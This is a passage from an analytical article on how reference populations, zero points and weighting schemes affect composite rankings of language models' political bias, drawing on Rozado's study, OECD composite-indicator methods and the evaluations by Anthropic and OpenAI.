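The reference population also depends on how one counts closely related models. Five of Rozado's 20 conversational models are Meta's Llama models, and three of those are different sizes of Llama 2. Each size counts as a separate model, so Meta's models together get five times the weight of xAI's one model in the means and standard deviations.

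Even adding an exact copy of a model can change the order. Suppose the developer of P releases a second version with identical scores, and the four-model comparison includes both versions and leaves out L. P is unusual on vocabulary and close to average on sentiment, so the copy slightly widens the vocabulary spread (from 0.0112 to 0.0117) and narrows the sentiment spread (from 0.115 to 0.103). The ratio rises from 0.098 to 0.113, above the threshold of 0.1. P therefore loses first place to R, which now has a composite of 0.47, compared with 0.42 for both versions of P.

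One remedy is to keep a single model per developer or family. One version of the leaderboard analysis in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) keeps only the model with the highest mean score in each namespace (roughly, each publisher's account), which leaves 718 entries. Keeping the best model is natural for a test of ability, but there is no such obvious choice for political bias. The Llama 2 models rank 4th, 9th and 11th in Rozado's table, so keeping the smallest would place the family differently from keeping the largest.

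A milder remedy is to keep every model but have close relatives share the weight of one model. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) does this for tests instead of models, giving each benchmark less weight when several have similar descriptions. When some benchmarks were listed several times, the average model moved 0.63 places under this weighting, compared with 1.95 places when every listing had full weight. The same idea works for a reference population. If each version of P counts as half a model in the mean and standard deviation, the original values return and P leads R again.

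Counting each model equally isn't always wrong, though, because different sizes of a model can behave quite differently. The two Gemma models rank 1st and 16th in Rozado's table, and treating them as one would discard real variation. The choice is harder for models like the Llama 3 pair, which rank 12th and 14th, because it is unclear how much new information the second one adds.

### When new models arrive

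AI companies release new models every few months, so anyone who maintains a ranking has to decide what to do with the old scores. Adding the new models to the reference population changes every earlier model's composite score, and some of those models may swap places.

All of Rozado's conversational models leaned left, but a newer group included an exception. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test based on role-played political scenarios, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81. If the seven were spread evenly over their range, their standard deviation would be about 6.7. Including Grok would raise it to about 13.7, which would roughly halve the z-score differences among the other seven.

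Grok's score was also the least certain. It varied so much across the 20 scenarios that its average has a standard error of about 6.9, and its lean to the right was not statistically significant. Moving Grok's average by one standard error would change the standard deviation for all eight models to about 11.7 or 15.7, depending on the direction, so the uncertainty in this one outlier affects every model's z-score.

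Recalculating the z-scores with each new generation also hides any movement that all the models share. Suppose the successors of P, Q, R and S are all 0.02 further right on vocabulary and 0.10 further right on sentiment. The means move by the same amounts and the standard deviations stay the same, so each successor gets the same composite as its predecessor, and the new table doesn't show that all four models moved right.

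A model's composite can also change when the model itself doesn't. Suppose P stays the same, but the successors to the other three models score 0.02 further right on vocabulary and 0.20 further right on sentiment. P's composite then falls from 0.56 to −0.58, and a reader comparing the two tables could easily conclude that P had moved sharply left.

For tracking countries over time, the OECD handbook recommends keeping the mean and standard deviation of a reference year, usually the first. Applied to language models, this method shows when models shift together and prevents the addition of new models from changing the order of older ones. However, it ties the scale to a set of models that becomes increasingly out of date.

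Some current leaderboards instead recalculate the z-scores when a model is added. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data. One of its two rankings is calculated in the same way as the political composite, with datasets in place of experiments. The live leaderboard had gained five more models by the time the paper appeared, and each addition changes the z-scores of all the existing models. ScoringBench is partly protected because it averages over 101 datasets, so no single standard deviation has much effect on the overall score. In a composite of four experiments, each standard deviation affects a quarter of the score.

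If a maintainer adds both new experiments and new models, either change could explain a different order. Lin and Lin avoided this problem by keeping the set of models fixed whenever they compared a small collection of benchmarks with a larger one. Doing the same would help show what a fifth political experiment adds.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Voting theorists have long studied rankings in which adding a third option can change the order of the first two. Such rankings violate "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that whether A ranks above B should depend only on A and B.

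The OECD handbook illustrates the failure with a Borda count, in which a country gets one point on each indicator for every country ranked below it. With seven indicators and four countries, the totals are 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. Removing d, which came last, changes the totals to 6 for a, 7 for b and 8 for c. This reverses the order of the top three, as in the example with model L.

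In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply voting theory to AI benchmarks, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They distinguish ordinal benchmarks, which use only each task's ranking of the models, from cardinal ones, which average numerical scores. They adapt a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that no ordinal method can accept every possible set of task rankings and also meet three conditions: no single task dictates the result, a model that beats another on every task ranks above it, and the order of two models doesn't depend on the other models.

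Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to a composite of z-scores, because the composite uses the sizes of the differences between models, not just their order. The composite meets Arrow's unanimity condition, since a model that is further right in every experiment also ranks further right overall. But it fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, because each z-score is divided by a standard deviation that depends on all the models in the population, so adding a model can change the order of the others. An average of raw scores would pass a simple version of this test, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' raw scores.

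Most direct evidence from real leaderboards involves rankings that average ranks or count wins, not z-scores. Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models in the accuracy ranking of HELM, a language-model benchmark. When they added the other 80%, the order of the top models changed considerably.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding a single weak model can change the order of the others. The researchers ranked 15 language models on a history test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 and finished last overall. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and didn't change GPT-3.5's. Claude dropped to fifth overall and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. The history test is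 one of 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and the researchers found such reversals in 44 of them.

Because they were looking for flips, that figure shows only how often one is possible. Sikder and Pillutla (2026) provide better evidence of how often flips happen. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, they replayed the history of four leaderboards for forecasting models and checked each update for pairs of top-ten models that had swapped places although neither model's results had changed. Under rules that rank each model against the others, 43 pairs swapped, in 31 of 226 updates. No pair swapped under a rule that divides each model's own errors by those of a fixed simple forecast.

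In one week of 2026, three unrelated organisations each added a model to one of these leaderboards, and the order of three existing entries reversed. Sikder and Pillutla explain that a new model usually moves the others only a little, so it reverses pairs that were already close. On that leaderboard, the typical gap between neighbours was 0.91 rank places and the smallest difference the data could reliably detect was 6.8, so most of the models that swapped were too close to rank reliably.

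This probably also holds for z-scores, since adding an ordinary model changes each standard deviation by only a few per cent. But one extreme model, such as L, can change a standard deviation a lot, whereas in a ranking by average rank an added model can push any other model down by at most one place per task. Any reversals caused by adding an ordinary model should therefore mostly be between models that are nearly tied, while adding a tuned model could also reverse the order of models that are further apart.

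Swaps also become more likely when the experiments rank the models differently. In seven cardinal and 11 ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ordered the models, the more the final ranking changed after alterations that should not have mattered. For the cardinal benchmarks, these included replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which compresses the differences between models on that task without changing their order. Z-scores would largely undo this compression because they restore every experiment's standard deviation to 1. But changing the reference population can have a similar effect, because it changes the standard deviations by which the scores are divided.

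*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces the debate about ranking reversals to 1983, when Belton and Gear showed that adding an option could reverse the order of existing ones in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for making decisions with several criteria. The paper gives a different condition for reversal, arguing that it is inevitable when the criteria vary in fewer than n − 1 independent ways, where n is the number of options. That rule doesn't hold for averaged z-scores. If all four experiments gave the same scores apart from their units, they would vary in only one independent way, yet adding a model could never make two others swap places.

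The choice of comparison models can also affect statistical tests. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that whether a common test finds a significant difference between algorithms A and B can depend on which other algorithms are included. They recommend tests that use only the results of A and B. For two language models, this would mean directly comparing their answers on the same political topics and public figures.

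### Whom to include

L is arguably relevant to the order of P and Q. In a Borda count, the bottom country gives no information about the top two, but a tuned model with a known lean gives some, because it shows how large a political difference in vocabulary can be. The four original models are at most 0.03 apart on vocabulary, while L is 0.10 to the left of the nearest. The gaps among the four look minor by comparison, so it seems reasonable to give them less influence.

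The best argument for a broad reference population is that a narrow one can turn noise into large z-scores. If the models are all similar, the standard deviation may consist mostly of chance differences, and dividing by it magnifies them. Including models known to differ politically makes the scale reflect real political differences. A broad population also makes the standard deviations less sensitive to adding one more ordinary product, and it lets base and tuned models appear on the same scale without special treatment.

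The tuned models are as extreme as their maker chose to make them. Training LeftwingGPT on more or less text, or on different magazines, would probably have changed its vocabulary score, and with it the weights used to compare GPT-4o with Claude. There is no obvious reason for that choice to affect the order of two commercial products. Adding a tuned model also reduces the influence of whichever experiment it is most extreme in, which may not be a noisy one.

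Rozado suspects that base models' incoherent writing weakens their measured political lean. If so, part of the gap between base and conversational models comes from text quality, but it would be included in the standard deviations as if it were political. He also notes that the base models' scores mostly don't matter to users.

Comparing only models that people use avoids these problems, and the composite then measures how far a product is from the average product. But "models people use" needs a definition. Gemma 1.1 2b and GPT-4o each count once among Rozado's 20 models, although far more people have talked to GPT-4o. Weighting models by their number of users would better describe the public's experience, but one or two popular products would then determine most of the scale.

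A ranking of 20 conversational models is probably better if its means and standard deviations come from those 20 alone. The other eight models can still be scored on the same scale, and LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT can still serve their main purpose, which is to show whether an experiment distinguishes left from right. Repeating the experiment with new texts would directly test whether small differences in vocabulary are mostly noise, which adding a tuned model does not do.

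## What a score of zero means

The reference population also determines where zero is. A composite score of zero means that a model leans as far left or right as the average model in that population. In the four-model example, P, Q and R lean left in both experiments but have positive composites, because S pulls the average to the left of them.

A score of zero means that a model is average among the models compared. This average may differ from an experiment's neutral point, which is the raw score that counts as leaning neither way. In the sentiment experiment, a model is at the neutral point if it writes equally warmly about left-wing and right-wing politicians. When people call a chatbot politically neutral, they usually mean something broader, such as fairness to both sides, and a model can be average or at a neutral point without being neutral in that sense.

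### Signed and absolute rankings

A signed ranking orders models from one political side to the other. An absolute ranking orders them by their distance from zero in either direction, so the result depends on which zero you use, even though this seems like the right way to rank models by how biased they are.

The table gives composites for the four models with three different zeros, using the same raw scores and standard deviations throughout. In the middle column, zero is the average of another invented group of models, which is 0.01 further left on vocabulary and 0.10 further left on sentiment. In the last column, zero is the neutral point, which is a raw score of 0 in both experiments.

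| Model | From the four models' average | From a more left-leaning average | From the neutral points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.56 | 1.45 | −2.19 |
| R | 0.55 | 1.43 | −2.20 |
| Q | 0.32 | 1.21 | −2.43 |
| S | −1.43 | −0.55 | −4.19 |
| Closest to zero | Q | S | P |

The signed order is P, R, Q, S in every column, but a different model is closest to zero each time.

If model i is further right than model j, it is closer to zero exactly when Cᵢ + Cⱼ is negative, because Cᵢ² − Cⱼ² = (Cᵢ − Cⱼ)(Cᵢ + Cⱼ) and the first factor is positive. Changing the population's means adds the same constant to every composite, which preserves the difference between two models but changes their sum by twice the constant. For Q and S, the sum goes from about −1.1 in the first column to about +0.7 in the second, and S becomes the closer of the two to zero. An absolute ranking therefore depends on the population's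 means as well as its standard deviations.

Adding the left-wing model L had the same effect. S, the furthest left of the four ordinary models, then had a composite of −0.39. This was the closest to zero of the five, so S would have ranked as the "least biased" model in a ranking by absolute value.

### What "least biased" means in Rozado's ranking

If every model leans left, the least left-leaning model is also the closest to the political centre, as P is in the last column of the table. Rozado's 20 conversational models lean left in nearly all the results he reports, so "least biased" in his published table can be read as "least left".

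This stops working once a model leans right. Suppose model T scores +0.05 on vocabulary and +0.60 on sentiment, and the standard deviations stay the same. T is then farther from the neutral points than S is (4.85 compared with 4.19). But a ranking that starts with the least left-leaning model would put T first.

RightwingGPT, for example, would come first in a signed ranking, but Rozado describes it and LeftwingGPT as the most biased models he tested. For these two, "most biased" must mean farthest from the centre in either direction.

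He can't mean distance from the average model, because he also writes that all six base models were less biased than any conversational model. If the reference population is the six base models and the 20 conversational ones, their 26 composites add up to zero. If the base models are further right, as their milder lean suggests, their average has to be 20/6, or 3.3, times as far from zero as the conversational models' average. The base models would then look more biased than the conversational ones. Including the tuned pair would change little if their composites roughly cancelled out.

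Rozado's composite doesn't measure distance from the political centre, because his formula subtracts the mean, though that reading would fit everything he writes about the three classes of model. He most likely sorted the models by their signed composites and then described the two ends of the list in ordinary political terms. Anyone repeating the exercise today would have to choose between ranking models by signed score and ranking them by distance from the centre, since recent versions of Grok have leaned right in some tests.

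### Are the experiments' neutral points sound?

An error in a neutral point doesn't affect a signed ranking, because standardising removes any constant shift. It does affect an absolute ranking measured from the neutral points and the claim that the models lean left.

In the vocabulary experiment, a model scores zero if its wording is equally far from both parties'. If Republican terms are rarer in everyday language, as Rozado thinks possible, ordinary prose would score below zero. If that score were −0.02, then relative to ordinary prose, R would be neutral, P would lean slightly right, and only Q and S would lean left.

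His check against news outlets doesn't show what a score of zero means, because the correlation of 0.80 with AllSides ratings would be the same if every outlet's score were 0.05 further left. The average score of the outlets that AllSides rates as centrist would be a better guide, at least for news prose.

In the policy experiment, the neutral point depends on how gpt-4o-mini labels the texts. A model that writes 600 centrist texts, 105 left-leaning ones and 105 right-leaning ones should score zero. If gpt-4o-mini mislabels one in ten of the centrist texts as left-leaning, that model scores −60/810, or −0.07.

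*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models make lopsided errors when they try to detect extreme political bias in text. It also found no significant link between a model's scores on ideology tests and its classification errors, so choosing a model with centrist scores to label the texts might not help. Having people from both parties label a sample of the texts would give some idea of how large the errors are.

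The sentiment experiment assumes that the left-wing and right-wing figures on its list deserve equally warm descriptions on average. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has argued that a score of zero on an orientation test is neutral, or that average public opinion is.

### Neutrality as people judge it

Some researchers doubt that a neutral point exists. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that moderate views between left and right are also a political position. Refusing to take a position is not neutral either, they argue, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, for example by presenting all reasonable views, and that every approximation has drawbacks.

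This is a good argument against treating any one zero as the true one. It is a weaker argument against signed rankings, because two people can agree that one model is further left than another without agreeing on where the centre is.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue, with both sides approving equally. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the remaining answers, they pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

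In one test, 7,434 Americans rated 1,600 AI answers on 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among raters on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Liberals rated most models' ordinary answers higher than conservatives did, by 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for GPT-5.4.

Grok 4.1's ordinary answers had a gap of only 0.01, as small as that of the balanced answers. But they leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, so the leans largely cancelled out. Both sides also liked Grok's answers less, at about 0.60. A composite of z-scores can hide opposite leans in the same way, since a model that scores +2 in one experiment and −2 in another averages zero.

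Equal approval is also open to dispute. People may approve of an answer because it flatters them, and some reject the idea that an issue has two sides. One participant complained that there was no other perspective on school vouchers because their supporters were wrong. Users' judgements can conflict with other measures. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Americans saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral, while two older Gemini models came last in Rozado's ranking.

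### Anthropic's even-handedness score

AI companies have tried to avoid having to locate a centre by checking how a model treats opposing requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, but from opposite political sides.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, then compares the two answers. It can judge the first better, the second better, or both similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the test, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

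A model would score 100% if the grader found that it served both sides about equally well in every pair. Its answers would not have to be centrist, since it could write excellent socialist essays and equally good libertarian ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

These scores don't show whether a model favours the left or the right. A model at 94% might favour the left in all the remaining pairs, or favour each side in half of them, so the score can't go directly into a signed composite. The grader's verdicts could provide the direction, though. If a model favoured the left in five pairs out of 100 and the right in one, its signed score would be (1 − 5)/100, or −0.04, and zero would mean no net favouritism.

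The meaning of "similarly helpful" is the main point open to dispute. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs in a sample, but most pairs passed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.55 between the two models. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar test.

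The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got better arguments. Claude failed such pairs, so Llama 4's low score is partly a result of Claude's stricter grading.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had to choose how strict to be. If the grader required words like "although" to appear in the same place in both answers, hardly any model would pass, but one that compared only length would miss slanted wording. The company also concedes that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure political bias.

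Recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. With 1,350 pairs, that means failures fell from about 69 to 23, which leaves few pairs to tell the best models apart.

### OpenAI's bias score

A month before Anthropic, OpenAI published a measure that looks for faults in single answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, looking for five faults:

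- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

Zero means the grader found no bias of any of these kinds. Like Anthropic's measure, this one doesn't show whether bias leans left or right. A centrist opinion counts as bias if the model presents it as its own, although the same text would score zero in Rozado's policy experiment.

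Zero is also unattainable in practice. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity score above zero. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A model's score would be easier to interpret relative to the reference answers' score than relative to zero.

The average also depends on what share of the questions are charged, because the models showed little or no bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, where political questions are rare, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias.

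Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* uses "least biased" differently from Rozado's ranking, to mean that the grader found fewer or milder faults. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they measured.

OpenAI wrote the standard and the reference answers and built both the grader and the models being tested. Stray and colleagues criticise the AI companies' measures for considering only the American liberal–conservative divide, failing to test human evaluations and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "neutral". The point about human evaluations is a little harsh on Anthropic, which did compare its graders' consistency with people's.

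### Elected politicians as a yardstick

Parliaments provide a political centre that no AI company or test maker chose. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) sets zero at the average position of 184 members of the Swiss National Council who answered the same questionnaire as the models. This zero is still an average, but of elected politicians, so a score to the left of it has a clear political meaning. It moves when voters elect a different parliament, even if the models stay the same, and it applies only to Swiss politics.

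In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) place language models among political parties instead of measuring from a single zero. They had the models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They then used the parties' own votes to fit a formula that predicts how political scientists rate each party on economic and cultural issues, and applied the formula to the models' votes.

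The parties closest to the models varied by country. In the Netherlands, the models were level with progressive and centre-left parties on economics but closer to the Christian Democrats on culture. In Norway, they were near the social democrats and socialists. In Spain, they were closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan nationalist parties.

This method relies on experts to place the parties, and on politicians to decide which motions come to a vote. The formula is also based on only nine to 15 parties per country. It would give coordinates even to a model that voted for almost everything, although such votes might reflect a tendency to agree more than an ideology.

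A combined ranking could subtract the politicians' average from each raw score instead of the models' average, while still dividing by the models' standard deviation. The order of the signed scores would stay the same, but zero would mark the average politician's score. The material needed to do this for Rozado's vocabulary experiment already exists. If each member of Congress were scored the same way as the models, the results would show where the average member falls and how many models are to the left of that point.

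## How much each experiment counts

Rozado weighted his four experiments equally by averaging their z-scores. An experiment's actual influence on the ranking, called its implicit weight, can still differ from that of the others, because experiments that correlate with each other pull the average in the same direction.

### Equal weights are a choice

The OECD handbook treats equal weighting as a choice of weights, because it implies that every measure is worth the same. Equal weighting can also disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about which measures matter most. The handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators. South Korea moves from fifth to second when weights based on experts' comparisons of the indicators replace equal weights, because the experts' weights favour technology exports and university education.

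Under equal weighting, a test's share of the composite also depends on what counts as one measure. Rozado averaged his three political orientation tests before combining them with the other results, so together they make up a quarter of the composite and each test makes up a twelfth. If he had entered each test separately, the composite would have had six equally weighted measures, and the tests would have made up half of it.

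Some researchers choose unequal weights instead. Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, scored six models on four measures and weighted them by "perceived importance". Partisanship counts for 45%, the strength of positive or negative sentiment for 25%, straying from the question for 25% and lack of objectivity for 5%. Chen gave objectivity so little weight because it overlaps with another measure and fluctuates a lot, which are both good reasons. The other three weights are harder to justify, and someone else could have picked 30% or 60% for partisanship. The measures are not standardised, so the influence of each one also depends on how much the six models differ on it.

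### Weights as exchange rates

In a linear average, the ratio of two variables' weights determines how much of one makes up for a given loss in the other, as Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo explain in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*. With equally weighted z-scores, one standard deviation to the left in one experiment cancels one standard deviation to the right in any other.

In the four-model example, the standard deviation is 0.0112 on vocabulary and 0.1146 on sentiment. A move of 0.01 to the left on vocabulary therefore cancels a move of about 0.10 to the right on sentiment. A model could move that far on sentiment by turning one in ten of its neutral texts about right-of-centre figures into positive ones. The size of the move that 0.01 on vocabulary cancels depends on the reference population. After the left-wing model L joins, it is only 0.03 on sentiment.

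Because the rate is constant, a high score in one experiment can make up for low scores in all the others. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on each. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries are very different.

The same can happen with political bias. Suppose model A has z-scores of +3, −1, −1 and −1, and model B has 0 in every experiment. With equal weights, both composites are 0, even though A is to the left of B in three of the four experiments. Saltelli and colleagues contrast this with a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It compares two models by giving each experiment's whole weight to the model that is further right, regardless of the margin. B would count as further right than A by 0.75 to 0.25. The weights in this method do measure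 importance, but the method ignores how far apart the models are.

Adding z-scores lets a left-leaning result in one experiment offset a right-leaning result in another. This is useful if the four experiments are imperfect measurements of a single political lean, because their random errors can cancel out. But the composite is misleading if a model really does recommend left-wing policies while writing warmly about right-wing politicians. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would penalise uneven results, but it needs positive numbers and many z-scores are negative. A simpler solution is to publish each model's four z-scores next to its composite.

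### Correlated experiments count more

One way to measure an experiment's implicit weight is to correlate its results with the composite. Write rₖⱼ for the correlation between experiments k and j, with rₖₖ = 1. The covariance of experiment k with the composite is the sum of row k of the correlation matrix, divided by the number of experiments K. The composite's variance is the sum of all the entries, divided by K². Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance makes K cancel:

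corr(zₖ, C) = Σⱼ rₖⱼ / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ)

Suppose experiments A, B and C correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with experiment D.

| | A | B | C | D | Row sum | Correlation with composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.51 |

The row sums add up to 10, so A's correlation with the composite is 2.8/√10 and D's is 1.6/√10. Squaring these correlations shows that A alone can predict 78% of the composite's variance and D alone can predict 26%, although both have a declared weight of 25%.

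The OECD handbook calls this problem double counting. If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. In the example, whatever A, B and C have in common gets up to three-quarters of the weight.

To give all four experiments the same correlation with the composite, the weights would have to be about 18% each for A, B and C and 45% for D. Each correlation would then be 0.75.

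An experiment can correlate highly with the composite without being indispensable. If you leave out A and average only B, C and D, A still correlates at 0.77 with the result. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates out the part of each indicator that the others can't predict. In the example, this unique part accounts for 3% of the composite's variance for A and 10% for D. Removing D would lose more information than removing A, B or C alone, even though D has less influence than those three have as a group.

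Standardising gives two experiments equal influence on the composite, because both rows of their correlation matrix add up to 1 + r, where r is the correlation between them. In the four-model example, vocabulary and sentiment correlate at 0.39 with each other, and each correlates at 0.83 with the composite. With three or more experiments, influence can be unequal even after standardising.

### Declared and actual influence in published rankings

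Published rankings often have this problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) gives the example of a dean who standardises scores for publications, teaching and administrative work and weights them equally. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications. As a result, teaching predicts 66% of the variance in the overall score and publications only 23%. A researcher could fairly complain that the dean values teaching about three times as much as publications.

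Paruolo and colleagues then examined six composite indicators, including two editions of the United Nations' Human Development Index. For each part of an index, they drew a smooth curve through a plot of the index against that part. They computed the correlation ratio, which is the variance of the curve's values divided by the variance of the index. This ratio is the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if that part were held fixed. If the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the part and the index.

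The table gives some of their results.

| Index | Part | Declared weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 0.21 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 0.65 |
| | Articles in citation indexes | 20% | 0.70 |
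| Human Development Index, 2009 | GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law and corruption | 20% | 0.76 |
| | Human development | 20% | 0.50 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 0.06 |

In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, recruiters' opinions have half the declared weight of the teacher–student ratio but more influence. When Saltelli and colleagues rescaled their measures of influence to add up to 100%, recruiters' opinions had 24% and the teacher–student ratio had 9%.

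In the 2009 Human Development Index, GDP had three times the weight of school enrolment but almost the same influence. The four indicators correlate so strongly that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 edition came closest to its stated aim, with three equally weighted parts whose ratios ranged only from 0.84 to 0.90.

Adjusting the weights often can't make the indicators count as much as intended. Paruolo and colleagues tried it on five indices and found that four would need negative weights to match the declared importance. With a negative weight, a university would lose points for doing better on an indicator. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, would need a weight of 41% for "sustainable world" and only 16% for "sustainable use of resources".

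The closest parallel to Rozado's equal weights is the Good Country Index, which Becker and colleagues studied. The index weights its seven components equally, at about 14% each. After rescaling, culture had 23.5% of the influence. International peace and security had 1.7%, because countries that do well on it tend to do worse on the other components. Becker and colleagues then looked for positive weights that would make the components' influence as equal as possible. With these weights, Ireland fell from first place to 21st, and Sudan rose 86 places among 125 countries.

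These indices rank countries and universities, and most of them were not standardised, so some of the mismatch comes from unequal variances. Rozado's z-scores equalise the variances but don't change the correlations. He doesn't publish the correlations between his experiments, so the experiments' implicit weights are unknown.

### Shared texts and a shared labeller

Rozado's vocabulary, policy and sentiment experiments probably correlate with each other more than with the orientation tests, because all three use the same text. The vocabulary experiment covers everything a model wrote, and the policy and sentiment experiments each score part of it. The orientation tests use a separate set of answers.

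Rozado chose each model's prompts at random from a list and also randomized the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. If by chance one model got prompts that elicited more left-leaning recommendations, both its policy score and its vocabulary score would move left. With hundreds of texts per model, this effect is probably small.

A model's writing style is likely to matter more, because its effect doesn't average out over many texts. If a small model writes vaguely, the labeller may mark its recommendations as centrist and its biographies as neutral, and the model may also use fewer partisan terms. It would then look less left-leaning in all three experiments for a reason that has little to do with politics.

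The policy and sentiment experiments also share a labeller, gpt-4o-mini, whose errors could make their results correlate. Only errors that differ between models can change a signed ranking, for example if gpt-4o-mini is more lenient towards prose that resembles its own. Rozado used gpt-3.5-turbo for the orientation tests.

The OECD handbook notes that different measures of the same thing will almost always correlate positively, so a high correlation is not a fault in itself. Its example is two indicators of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which correlated at 0.88. Statistics alone can't show whether these should count as one indicator or two. Correlations between Rozado's experiments are desirable where they come from the models' politics, but where they come from shared errors, the ranking counts the same errors more than once.

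Averaging removes less error when the experiments share some of their errors. Suppose all four experiments measure the same lean equally well, and 64% of the variance in each set of z-scores comes from that lean and 36% from error. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces their variance to 0.36/4, or 0.09. But if half of the error variance in the vocabulary, policy and sentiment experiments is common to all three, the composite's error variance is 0.158, about the same as from averaging 2.3 experiments with independent errors.

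The orientation tests would also lose influence, although in this example they are as accurate as the other experiments. Their correlation with the composite would be 0.82, compared with 0.92 for each of the other three.

### How noise affects an experiment's weight

Random error changes an experiment's influence even when it isn't shared. The reliability r of an experiment is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest, 1 − r, is noise. If t is a model's true position in standard deviations and e is random error with a standard deviation of 1, the z-score is

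z = √r · t + √(1 − r) · e

A true difference of one standard deviation between two models therefore shrinks to √r in the z-scores, or 0.5 if the reliability r is 0.25. The experiment's z-scores still have a variance of 1, like those of every other experiment.

Suppose four experiments measure the same lean with independent errors, and three have a reliability of 0.81 while the fourth has a reliability of 0.25. If two models truly differ by one standard deviation, the expected difference in their z-scores is 0.9 in each of the first three experiments and 0.5 in the fourth, so the expected difference in the composite, which averages the four, is 0.8. The fourth experiment contributes 16% of this difference but 57% of the composite's noise variance.

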